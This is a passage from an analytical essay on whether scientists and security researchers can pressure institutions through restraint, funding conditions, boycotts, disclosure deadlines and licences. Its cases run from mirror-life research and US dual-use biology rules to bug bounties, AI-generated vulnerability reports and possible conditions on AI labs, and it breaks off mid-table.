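Some scientists had hoped to create mirror bacteria, but in December 2024 several of them joined a group of 38 who advised against it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), they argued that mirror bacteria might escape both the immune systems of humans, animals and plants and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of species. Most of the group had at first been sceptical of the danger, but they concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that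 the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work.

The group asked for no new restrictions on making most individual mirror molecules, some of which may become useful medicines. Sebastian Oehm, one of its members, told BBC Science Focus (*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*) that this debate is easier than most because mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. AI research can't be divided this way. The student's method makes training cheaper, which makes it both useful and possibly dangerous.

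Researchers have followed the call so far. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a similar statement after another meeting at Asilomar. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus likewise reported no known active projects. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. These accounts can all be true if those laboratories have since dropped that aim, but outsiders cannot be sure they have.

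Restraint has also required little sacrifice. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) notes that mirror life may still be 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has had to give up a nearly finished project. Scientists already disagree about which intermediate steps to forbid. Some would forbid a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, while others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger. He points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and he expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria.

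US funding policy has followed the scientists' advice. In 2019 the National Science Foundation made two grants for work towards mirror cells, together worth nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. The policy came 19 months after the group's request to funders.

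| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 papers, 2011 | Mirror organisms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What already existed | The technique, but few of the risky experiments | Two finished papers | Some mirror molecules, but no organism |
| What people were to hold back | Two kinds of experiment | Parts of the methods | The creation of any mirror organism |
| Who asked | Leaders of the field | A government advisory board | 38 scientists, some of whom had wanted to build one |
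| What happened | No known breach in seven months, then rules for grant holders | Publication after revision | No known projects, and a US funding ban |

The mirror-life group chose to be open about the danger, although a public warning can attract people who want to cause harm. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues think secrecy would be infeasible, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would make rival countries suspicious of one another. They want the United States to share its risk assessments, especially with China, and to promise never to build mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying. Combining openness with that promise works only if people can describe a danger without explaining how to create it. A warning that "setting one group of components by hand makes training cheaper" would give away most of the student's idea.

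### How the US rules work

The US government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, as the advisory board was reversing itself on bird flu. The policy covered a project only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus, and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as one expected to make an agent more harmful. The researcher assessed the risk and, if necessary, worked out a plan with the funding agency to reduce it. The plan could specify when and where to publish, or include a request that the researcher voluntarily leave something out. In extreme cases the agency could classify the work or refuse to pay for it.

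A second policy, in 2014, required universities and other institutions that received federal money to set up committees to find and oversee such projects. In 2017 the government added a review before funding for work expected to create, transfer or use especially dangerous enhanced pathogens, but kept the 2012 provisions on publication.

Lists are easy to apply, but experts told the National Academies that the rules covered harmless work on listed agents and missed worrying work on others. A 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and widened their reach. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for the government to revise or replace the policy.

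The replacement came in July 2026 and has no list of agents. It forbids federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if significant harm to society could follow. Most of the outcomes resemble the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The new policy also forbids funding for life-science research done in countries, or by foreign institutions and people, that the government considers a concern.

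A scientist who applies for a grant must declare in writing whether the project is dangerous or might become so. If so, an independent review body examines the plan and advises the agency, normally within 90 days. Each year, the same body may also audit up to 25 percent of the declarations in which applicants reported nothing to review. If it audited the full 25 percent at random, a scientist who made one false declaration a year would have a 58 percent chance of being audited at least once in three years (1 − 0.75^3). But the policy sets no minimum, so the actual chance could be far lower.

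Penalties include immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years without new federal money for life sciences. An agency may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's violation too. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded dangerous research every year. Institutions without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though refusing could hurt their chances if they later apply for federal funding. Stopping privately funded work altogether would take a new law, according to the policy.

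Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves one of the foreign parties of concern. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a new biological agent on a computer, but the rules would apply to a proposal to make it in a laboratory. For now, the strictest rules in biology don't cover the kind of work that most AI researchers do. The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

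The provisions on publication are also weak. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal advises them to. Journals "should consider" setting up a review procedure, and editors "could consider" examining a worrying manuscript more strictly. Funders have more control because they approve plans in advance, and these can require a researcher to limit what they share or to alert a publisher before submitting a paper. Even these plans are meant to prevent the dangerous experiment.

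The new system was still unfinished in late 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, all the research NIH had already flagged was to stay on hold until detailed rules were ready. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

### Looking for papers that nobody wrote

If the rules work well, their main effect will be invisible, because scientists will have dropped or changed projects that would have produced dangerous papers. Researchers can count the papers that journals reject or redact, ask scientists what they know, and search the published literature, but all of these methods miss scientists who quietly chose another topic.

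Few restrictions on publication appear in the record. In June 2017 a White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported using voluntary redaction in a plan under the 2012 policy. Campbell reported that *Nature* had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and had rejected none because of the risk. Agencies and editors may have been too lenient, or scientists may have removed the worst problems earlier. Six papers at one journal are too few to show which, and researchers with really dangerous results may never have submitted them.

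The National Academies also concluded that most life scientists knew little about biosecurity, the effort to prevent deliberate misuse of biology. The evidence for this was mostly anecdotal, because the committee did no survey of its own and relied on commissioned papers and expert presentations at two meetings. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, said that few of his colleagues knew about the rules, and another speaker cited a paper from 2008. It would be more useful to know how well the few laboratories that work on dangerous agents understand the rules, since a biologist who studies yeast has little need to know rules about Ebola. Those laboratories get more training, but it concentrates on preventing accidents.

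Scientists who are unaware of dual-use rules do not necessarily oppose them. The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) found that there may be considerable support among life scientists for oversight that the scientific community develops and runs. Life scientists also needed clearer guidance on which research was of concern and what they could do about it.

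Fifteen years later, the people who apply the rules were still asking for clarity. For *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in Nevada for two days in October 2024 to discuss that year's policy. They recorded 18 discussions and coded more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its terms vague and its requirements expensive and unfunded. One said those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Others feared research would move to places with weaker rules.

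The workshop is good evidence about why compliance might fail. Two universities could read the same sentence in the policy and reach opposite conclusions about a project. The workshop can't show how often this would happen, because the organisers invited participants through professional networks and the policy had not yet taken effect. The participants' complaint about vagueness may apply even more to the 2026 policy, which replaces a list of agents with a judgement about risk and adds heavier penalties for getting it wrong. A cautious university could respond by blocking harmless work.

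*Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office, compares US guidance with the public documents of ten members of the G20 group of large economies. Nine had something comparable to at least one of the ten main components the office identified in the US guidance. Australia, Canada and China had similar language for most of the extra US precautions on high-risk agents and research. The office did not examine enforcement, so its report does not show whether these documents change what scientists do. Still, the existence of written rules elsewhere weakens the common argument that restraint at home is pointless because other countries have none.

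*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search of published work. It covers 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website for biology research that has not yet been peer reviewed. Of these, 2,361 (4.5 percent) matched keywords from US and international control lists. An AI model read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It gave 232 papers an average score of at least 3 on one or more criteria. If the other matches were similar, about 550 papers, or 1 percent of the collection, would reach that level.

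Those 232 papers are not all dangerous. No experts checked the scores on a large scale, and a paper on preventing an epidemic can score highly because it covers the same subjects as one that would help cause an epidemic. A paper also has 17 chances to cross the threshold. When the researchers repeated the scoring, the consistency of the model's scores fell below the usual standard for reliable conclusions on every criterion. A second model gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from the first, so the count depends heavily on which model is used.

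The screening shows that sensitive subjects appear routinely in open papers, and that authors can post these papers without the checks some journals apply. It can't show what the rules achieved, because the sample has no papers from before 2012 for comparison and the researchers didn't separate federally funded work from the rest. They also didn't read the methods sections, where a careful author would have left something out.

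A stronger test would compare papers on the 15 listed agents with papers on similar unlisted ones, before and after 2012, in the United States and elsewhere. If only American papers on listed agents became rarer or less detailed, the rules would be a likely cause. But the test would not show whether scientists had withheld results, avoided the experiments or moved the work abroad, which have very different implications for safety.

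### Keeping pathogen data out of AI training

AI gives biologists another reason to think about what they publish. Developers train language models on scientific papers and other models on genetic sequences, so a biologist who posts a paper or dataset may also be providing training data. Some developers have started to leave material out of that data. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences it released in 2025.

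Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the same idea on language models that year by removing text on dual-use biology from the training data. Sharma and colleagues report that the filtered models kept their general abilities and were much harder to retrain on dangerous material than models given safeguards only after training. However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user supplies it along with a question.

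Filtering works best on rare knowledge. Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of the documents that contain a certain fact from a model's training data. If only two documents contain it, there is an 81 percent chance that the filter removes both. If fifty do, the filter will miss about five on average, and the chance that it removes them all is about half a percent. A model may not learn much from five mentions, but the developer can't count on that. New results are rare by definition, so a biologist who has just produced one has more influence over what models learn than anyone trying to filter old textbooks.

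Sharma and colleagues propose using their screening method to choose which papers developers should leave out of training data. The method would need to become much more reliable first. They also suggest that authors tick a box on preprint websites to mark sensitive work, so that developers could filter it out and it could still be published. Journals could publish abstracts openly but restrict detailed methods to researchers who have proved their identity, as some human genetic databases already do.

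This last proposal resembles the plan that failed for the bird flu papers. The genetic databases show that controlled access can work if an institution has an application form, a committee and a user agreement ready before the data arrive. In 2012 officials tried to create all of this in a few weeks, for two papers that much of the field had already heard about. Campbell's questions about who chooses the readers would still need answers, and an approved reader could still pass the file on.

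The tick-box and the filter have a different weakness, because both depend on the AI developer's cooperation. A careless company could ignore the mark or even use it to find the most sensitive papers. A biologist who worries mainly about careless developers would have to keep the details off the open internet. The student has the same problem, because a note on a public paper asking labs not to use the training method would stop only the labs that chose to obey it.

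### Why a funder can set conditions that an author cannot

The National Academies judged that intervening early in a project is more appropriate, and probably more effective, than intervening at publication. US law also favors early intervention. The First Amendment severely limits the government's power to stop people from communicating research it did not fund. The government has more, though not unlimited, freedom to set terms for research it funds.

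A funder also has more leverage than an author under the earlier formula, (s − t)(1 − r)V. Suppose a biologist receives $500,000 a year in federal grants and would lose five years of funding for a false declaration, so V, the money at stake, is $2.5 million. Let r, the chance of replacing the money from another source, be 0.3. If an honest declaration keeps the grant and a false one loses it only when an audit exposes the lie, then s − t, the amount by which honesty raises the chance of keeping the money, equals the chance of exposure. If that chance is 25 percent, the government's leverage is 0.25 × 0.7 × $2.5 million, or about $440,000. If it is 5 percent, the leverage is $87,500. Few experiments are worth $440,000 to the person doing them, but some might be worth $87,500, so the strength of the deterrent depends heavily on how many declarations the reviewers audit.

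The biologist's university may have far more to lose. If it receives $200 million a year, a five-year ban would cost it $1 billion, so its managers have a strong reason to check the biologist's declaration themselves. The government can leave much of the monitoring to them.

The student has none of the government's advantages. A lab no longer needs the student once it has the training method, but a grant holder still needs the government's next payment. The government can also wait for years without losing anything, and it has already put the condition in thousands of contracts, so no applicant expects an exemption. Arrow's paradox doesn't apply to grants either, because applicants know what money is worth before they receive it.

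However, a funder has power only over people who need its money. The NIH rules of 1976 did not bind private companies, though many chose to follow them. The 2026 policy still can't stop dangerous research at a company that takes no federal grants. AI labs pay for their research from revenue and investment, so a government agency or foundation could not control them by threatening to withdraw a grant.

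A foundation that funds AI safety research could ask independent researchers who hold its grants to show it any capability-relevant insight before publishing, and could pay those who agree to wait, as Szilard suggested for young physicists. If four of them reported the same training method, the foundation would know, even if each believed that nobody else had the idea. It could then ask all four to follow one decision, which would reduce the unilateralist's curse. But it would need staff who can recognise a dangerous idea, and the labs are trying to hire the same people. It would also have little influence over a student whose grant had ended.

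## Do companies change their conduct when outsiders attach conditions?

People who don't fund an organisation can still refuse to tell it what they know or to work with it. Computer security researchers have long done so, because they often find flaws in other people's products. A flaw that an attacker could exploit is a *vulnerability*, which the product's maker, the *vendor*, can repair by releasing a *patch*.

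### No More Free Bugs

In March 2009, at a security conference in Vancouver, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov, all well known for finding security flaws, announced that in most cases they would stop giving vulnerabilities to vendors for free. Dai Zovi and Sotirov held up a sign that read "No More Free Bugs" while Miller spoke. In *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021), a history based on interviews, Miller recalled objecting that vendors paid their own staff for the same work.

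Dai Zovi had other reasons, according to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*. Researchers who reported a flaw in good faith risked a lawsuit or worse, and some vendors had pressured researchers' employers. He also thought vendors who relied on volunteers were cheating their paying customers, who deserved a company that looked for its own mistakes.

The refusal was believable because the researchers could sell their findings elsewhere. Two security firms bought vulnerabilities, as did governments and criminals. A hacking contest at the conference paid $5,000 for each flaw, and Miller thought one contestant could have sold a flaw in Internet Explorer for at least $50,000.

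Vendors could also have afforded to pay. Sutton (2009), in *Hugs Not Bugs*, counted 46 critical security advisories from Microsoft in 2008, which would have cost $230,000 at the contest's price. He doubled the figure because one advisory can cover several flaws, but the total was still under $500,000, less than the salaries of three or four experienced bug hunters. Vendors said they feared that researchers would demand ever larger sums and threaten to publish the flaws if they weren't paid. Sutton found this unconvincing because a researcher who wanted the highest price would sell to someone else and never approach the vendor.

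Sutton had run one of the two buying programmes. By his account, it paid the researcher, warned its own customers, and then gave the details to the vendor for free. This was a weakness in the campaign, because Microsoft still got the flaw when a researcher refused to give it to the company and sold it to such a programme instead.

Many researchers stopped reporting. About nine months later, Miller and Dai Zovi concluded that the campaign wasn't working. They had expected vendors to beg for the reports to resume, but Miller told Fisher that the companies were "happy as hell". Customers can't measure how secure a program is, but they can see how often its maker patches it. Fewer reports led to fewer patches, so the software looked safer.

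Miller was recalling this twelve years later, and nobody seems to have counted the missing reports. Still, the leverage model doesn't specify who estimates the value of the information, and his account suggests that this matters. The programs' users would have gained a lot from the reports. For a vendor's managers, each report meant immediate work and bad publicity, and the attack it prevented might never have come. A lab would more easily see the value of the student's cheaper training method, because the saving would show up in its computing bill.

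Miller also saw how long a withheld flaw can last. He once prepared two ways of breaking into Apple's Safari browser for the contest, then learned that he could win only once. He told nobody about the spare and used it to win the following year. Apple's customers had been exposed the whole time, and Miller assumed that other people could have found the same flaw. Pedram Amini, who worked on both buying programmes, remembered three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same bug at about the same time. Some flaws are evidently much more likely than others to be found by someone else, and a researcher who has just found one can't easily tell which kind it is.

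### Did the campaign lead to bug bounties?

A *bug bounty* is a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered cash and merchandise in 1995, and Mozilla began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. After the campaign, bounties spread to much larger companies. Google started paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010, followed by Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. Apple waited until 2016, and at first paid only researchers it had invited.

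The campaigners got what they had asked for, but the timing gives little reason to think that their refusal forced anyone to agree. No large vendor is known to have given in during the nine months when researchers were holding back. Microsoft, which Sutton had said should act first, took four years. Vendors also had other reasons to start paying. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, told Fisher that its bounty was partly an attempt to compete with the underground market, where buyers paid far more but required a working exploit and exclusive rights to it. Mozilla's scheme had by then run for years without the runaway demands that other vendors feared. Miller guesses that the campaign raised awareness, and that some of the young researchers who heard about it later became security executives who believed in paying.

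The hacking contest seems to have got vendors to act faster than the boycott did. Dragos Ruiu started it in 2007 because he was annoyed with Apple. He had sent the company an advance copy of a talk about flaws in its products, and its lawyers had sent back a letter ordering the speaker to stop. Ruiu then invited reporters to watch people try to break into a MacBook. As press coverage grew, many vendors began to schedule patches for just before the contest, hoping to spoil the entries. Vendors hurried only when reporters were watching, and the boycotters, unlike the contestants, were keeping quiet about flaws.

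Bounties were also a cheap concession. The security company Sophos has paid $599,695 for 1,343 vulnerabilities since December 2017, or about $447 each, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. It also promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules, which addresses Dai Zovi's complaint about lawsuits. In return, vendors set conditions of their own, commonly forbidding researchers to discuss a flaw until the vendor agrees.

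### Deadlines for fixing flaws

Other researchers gave vendors their reports for free but set a date for publishing them. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. It tells each vendor that it will publish the details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that is nearly ready can have 14 extra days.

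For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to fix vulnerabilities. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, a team at Google, now gives vendors 90 days before it publishes a vulnerability, and they have nearly always released a patch first. By late July 2025, the team had applied this deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published only 95 (4.5 percent) before users could get a patch. One vendor's responses for one product became 40 percent faster over seven years, and another vendor doubled how often it released security updates.

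Those two vendors are Project Zero's own examples of success, so they are weak evidence about the typical vendor. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, published fuller figures. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier and 67 days for flaws reported in 2019. Only one fix in 2021 missed both the deadline and the extra two weeks.

| Vendor | Average days to fix, 2019 reports | Average days to fix, 2021 reports |
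|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 15 |
| All others | 63 | 29 |

If each vendor's share of the reports had stayed as it was in 2019, about two thirds of the improvement would have come from the last row. That row combines dozens of companies and projects, and Schoen warns that the team may have looked at different ones in 2021. Apple and Microsoft improved by only about 10 percent each. Every flaw in the table also had a deadline, so the figures can't show how fast the same vendors would have fixed them without one. Schoen adds that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they trust them. Some vendors have reportedly put the team's reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. If so, part of the gain came from delaying fixes for flaws that other researchers found.

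*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the early 2000s to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, it would have a 26 percent chance of releasing it within 30 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5 percent, the 30-day chance would rise to 53 percent and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

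Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted Arora and colleagues' data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones, possibly because researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. The blog then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for severity, and concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to fix. That conclusion appears to be backwards, because a positive coefficient in this type of model means a higher rate of patching, and the coefficient for private reports was positive on average. The model also explained little of the variation.

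The dispute matters because researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so the answer depends on how well an economist corrects for their choices. Arora and colleagues' estimate is more careful than the blog's, but both use data from before most vendors had a routine for handling reports. Rivalry between vendors may also explain some of the speed of patching. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the number of other vendors sharing a flaw affected how soon a vendor patched it, even when the others sold to a different market. Vendors that share a flaw have reason to hurry, because once one releases a patch, attackers can study it and target the products that still have the flaw.

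On this evidence, deadlines probably speed up repairs, but nobody has measured well by how much. Project Zero's threat has several advantages over the 2009 boycott. The team has extended its deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases, so a vendor has little hope of getting more time. The team also asks for repairs, which the vendor's customers want anyway. And the vendor can't ignore publication, because reporters and attackers will both read the details.

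But a deadline is a threat to publish, which is the opposite of withholding. The boycotters kept information from vendors who were content not to have it, while Project Zero gives the vendor the information on the first day and threatens to give it to everyone else. The chance that someone else will find the same thing weakens a researcher who withholds an idea, but it can help one who sets a deadline. A vendor that expects someone else to expose a flaw has less reason to fear Project Zero in particular but more reason to repair the flaw quickly, which is what the team wanted.

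For the same reason, the success of disclosure deadlines is poor evidence that a lab would change its conduct to obtain a training method. It is better evidence about findings that a lab would rather keep quiet, such as a way to get around its safeguards. Even then, the threat to publish depends on the researcher's willingness to carry it out. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws helps attackers very little, because most attacks need several flaws in sequence and anyone skilled enough to use its reports could find others. A researcher who thinks a finding is dangerous can't make that argument, and so can't credibly threaten to publish it.

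### When AI finds the flaws

The bargaining position of people who find flaws has weakened sharply in 2026. The clearest record is the blog of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of devices. During 2025, people seeking curl's bounty sent in more and more chatbot-written reports, many describing flaws that didn't exist. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026.

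Junk reports then almost vanished, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the project was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood began. Nearly all the reporters were using AI. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that in May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. During one week in October, it received about ten a day.

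People sent curl more and better reports after it stopped paying for them. Two changes happened close together, and the figures can't separate their effects. Ending the bounty removed the reason to send junk in the hope of a payment, and AI models became much better at finding real flaws. The improvement in AI models does more to explain why good reports kept coming. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), present bounties as a product of what he called the artisanal era, when a project had to offer money to get people to spend time and energy looking for flaws.

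Several people now often report the same flaw, because they run the same tools. On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a single email listing 45 possible vulnerabilities, all but one of low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg takes the view that somebody else would probably have found them if the project had not signed up for the service. Another company, Aisle, had already accounted for 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year using its own AI tools, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). If ten other people scan a program and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is 89 percent. Someone who withholds that flaw in the hope of a concession has therefore lost about nine tenths of their leverage.

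A threat to publish has also lost force, at least for minor flaws, because it puts no pressure on a project that wants them reported publicly. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that since 26 October, curl has wanted people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public from the start, and that more than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below the "high" level.

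The curl project still fixes the flaws people report, mostly for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users and damage its reputation, and that some of its developers sell support under contracts that require secure releases. These obligations would apply regardless of who found the flaw or what that person wanted.

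Large companies are in a similar position but have more resources. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its own products through its open-source bounty, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. It plans to report on a redesign in early 2027. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that one of Google's own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Sophos argues that AI gives makers of closed software an advantage over outsiders, since only they can use it on the source code. Sophos has a commercial interest in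 seeming well defended, but its argument is sound and also applies to AI labs.

The labour of checking reports and repairing flaws has become scarce. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and reports rarely include a fix. Developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, have said that Google is overwhelmed and that the backlog is affecting how it handles Android repairs. A deadline is less useful against an overloaded volunteer than against a company that has been stalling, because the volunteer may be unable to meet it. An outsider who offers a tested repair, however, has something that maintainers need and can't easily get elsewhere.

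### The KAIST boycott

Researchers can also put pressure on an institution by refusing to work with it, which doesn't require them to have any particular secret. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university of science and technology, opened a research centre on AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. On 4 April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of the whole university. They would not visit it, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

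KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that it would do no research contrary to human dignity, including on weapons that lacked meaningful human control. Walsh and his colleagues called off the boycott within days.

KAIST can't have lost any collaborations before it replied, because they take months to arrange, and few of the signatories are likely to have had joint projects with it anyway. It did stand to lose its reputation among foreign scientists, and the letter was sure to get press coverage because it came out days before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The demand was also easy to meet. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST only had to clarify its plans. The centre stayed open, with Hanwha as a partner, and continued its work, including navigation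 for unmanned submarines and systems to support military commanders. Outsiders had no way to check where that work might lead. The boycott did get KAIST to make a public promise that it had not made before and that later critics could quote.

### The pledge against Star Wars

Physicists organised a much larger refusal in the 1980s, but it achieved less. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars" to its critics. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. They thought the shield was technically unworkable and likely to speed up the arms race. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the top twenty US physics departments.

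The academics who boycotted the programme would accept nothing short of its cancellation, so its managers had nothing to gain by making concessions. The managers could also do without them, because most of the money went to arms companies and government weapons laboratories, and enough other academics applied to use up the universities' share.

The organisers wanted to influence Congress and the public more than the programme's managers. The pledge made it hard for the government to imply that leading scientists backed the plan, which may have helped sway both. Congress approved about $3.5 billion for 1987, although the administration had asked for more than $5 billion. But Congress had also cut the request for 1985, before the pledge existed, and it was under pressure to reduce the budget deficit. It also heard technical arguments from individual experts. David Parnas, a computer scientist,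 resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 and publicly explained why nobody could trust the software the shield would need. The programme continued until 1993, when the Clinton administration reorganised it after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A patent owner can set legally enforceable conditions on how others use an invention. CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at chosen places, and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on its use in plants and animals. In 2016 the institute licensed the method to Monsanto, then the world's largest seed company, but forbade three uses. Monsanto could not use CRISPR to create *gene drives*, altered genes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. It also could not use it to make plants with sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy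 new seed every year, or to develop tobacco products. The institute's licences for medicine also forbid changing the DNA of human embryos or reproductive cells.

Monsanto accepted the terms, and no breach has become public. This looks like the most complete success of these cases, but the three prohibited uses were worth little to the company. After an outcry in 1999, it had publicly promised not to sell sterile-seed technology. Tobacco was not an important part of its business, and a company that sells seed every year has little use for genes that spread by themselves. The terms may matter more because of what other companies would otherwise have done later with the same method, which nobody can observe directly.

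The arrangement still solves several problems that a researcher with a secret cannot. A patent is public, so Monsanto knew what it was buying before it agreed. The company would have needed permission even if its scientists had learned the method from a journal or worked it out themselves. The institute also keeps its power after the handover, because it can cancel the licence of a company that breaks the terms. A patent would help the student less, because labs keep their training methods secret, whereas a rival or regulator can buy a gene-edited seed and test it.

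### Leverage or reputation?

The cases differ on the three terms of the leverage model that matter most here.

| Case | Could the target do without the outsiders? | Cost of complying | Was the threat believable? | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No More Free Bugs | Yes, and it seemed to benefit | Low | Yes, since other buyers existed | Nothing for nine months; bounties later |
| 90-day deadlines | It could not stop publication | Moderate | Yes, with very few exceptions | Usually released a patch in time |
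| KAIST boycott | Mostly, apart from their good opinion | Very low | Yes, since refusing cost the signers little | Gave a public assurance |
| SDI pledge | Yes | The whole programme | Yes, but it offered no terms | Continued |
| CRISPR licences | Not legally | Low | Yes, with a contract behind it | Accepted the terms |

Every group in the table meant what it said, and believable threats were common, but they were plainly not enough on their own. The model fits the licences and the deadlines best, because in both cases the target could avoid a definite loss by complying, and complying was a burden it could bear. The model also explains why the SDI pledge didn't sway the programme's managers. It predicts the outcome of the 2009 boycott correctly only if V is the value that the vendor's managers saw in a report, which was close to zero.

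Concern for its reputation explains more of KAIST's response than the loss of anything the researchers were withholding. Reputation probably also accounts for part of the effect of deadlines, because missing one brings news coverage as well as a security risk. The timing of a response helps to distinguish concern for reputation from the effect of losing outsiders' help. An institution that gives in within a day is protecting its reputation, because it hasn't had time to miss that help. An institution responding to the loss of help would hold out at first and give in as its losses grew, but none of these cases clearly shows that pattern.

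The two kinds of pressure also tend to produce different concessions, a patch in one case and an assurance in the other. Anyone can install a patch and test whether it fixes the flaw. An assurance protects an institution's name as soon as its president gives it, even if the institution doesn't keep it, so people who rely on reputational pressure need a way to check later whether the institution kept its word.

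Researchers who worry about what an idea might do can set public conditions on working with a lab or lending it their names without revealing the idea. A public condition on sharing the idea would reveal that it exists. The scientists who boycotted KAIST could state their terms publicly because they were withholding only their collaboration and their names. AI researchers could likewise refuse to visit a lab, review its work or advise it, and announce what would change their minds.

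## What could a condition on an AI lab require, and could anyone check it?

A researcher who bargains with a lab has to ask for something the lab can accept and an outsider can later verify. The table compares five requests that the student with the cheaper training method could make.

| Request | Main cost to the lab | How outsiders could check | State law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety method | Staff time, and any lead the method gives over rivals | Read it and try it | No requirement |
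| Report serious incidents | Embarrassment and legal exposure | Only if the incident comes to light another way | Required in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Admit outside evaluators | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Ask the evaluators | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Use the idea only for safety work | Most of the idea's commercial value | Inspect the lab's training code | No requirement |
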